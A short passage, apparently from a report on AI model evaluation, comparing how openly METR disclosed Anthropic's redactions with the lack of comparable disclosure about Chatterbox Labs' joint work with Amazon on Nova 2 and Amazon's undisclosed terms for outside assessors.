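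METR had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where they are relying on METR's judgement, though they still cannot check the redacted evidence.

Nothing comparable is public for Chatterbox Labs' work on Nova 2. Both papers about it are joint publications with Amazon, and neither explains whether the firm could have published a critical report alone. Readers therefore do not know whether Amazon asked for anything to be left out. Stanford CRFM found that Amazon disclosed paying other outside firms to assess Nova Premier but did not disclose the terms, which would include any control Amazon had over the release of results.
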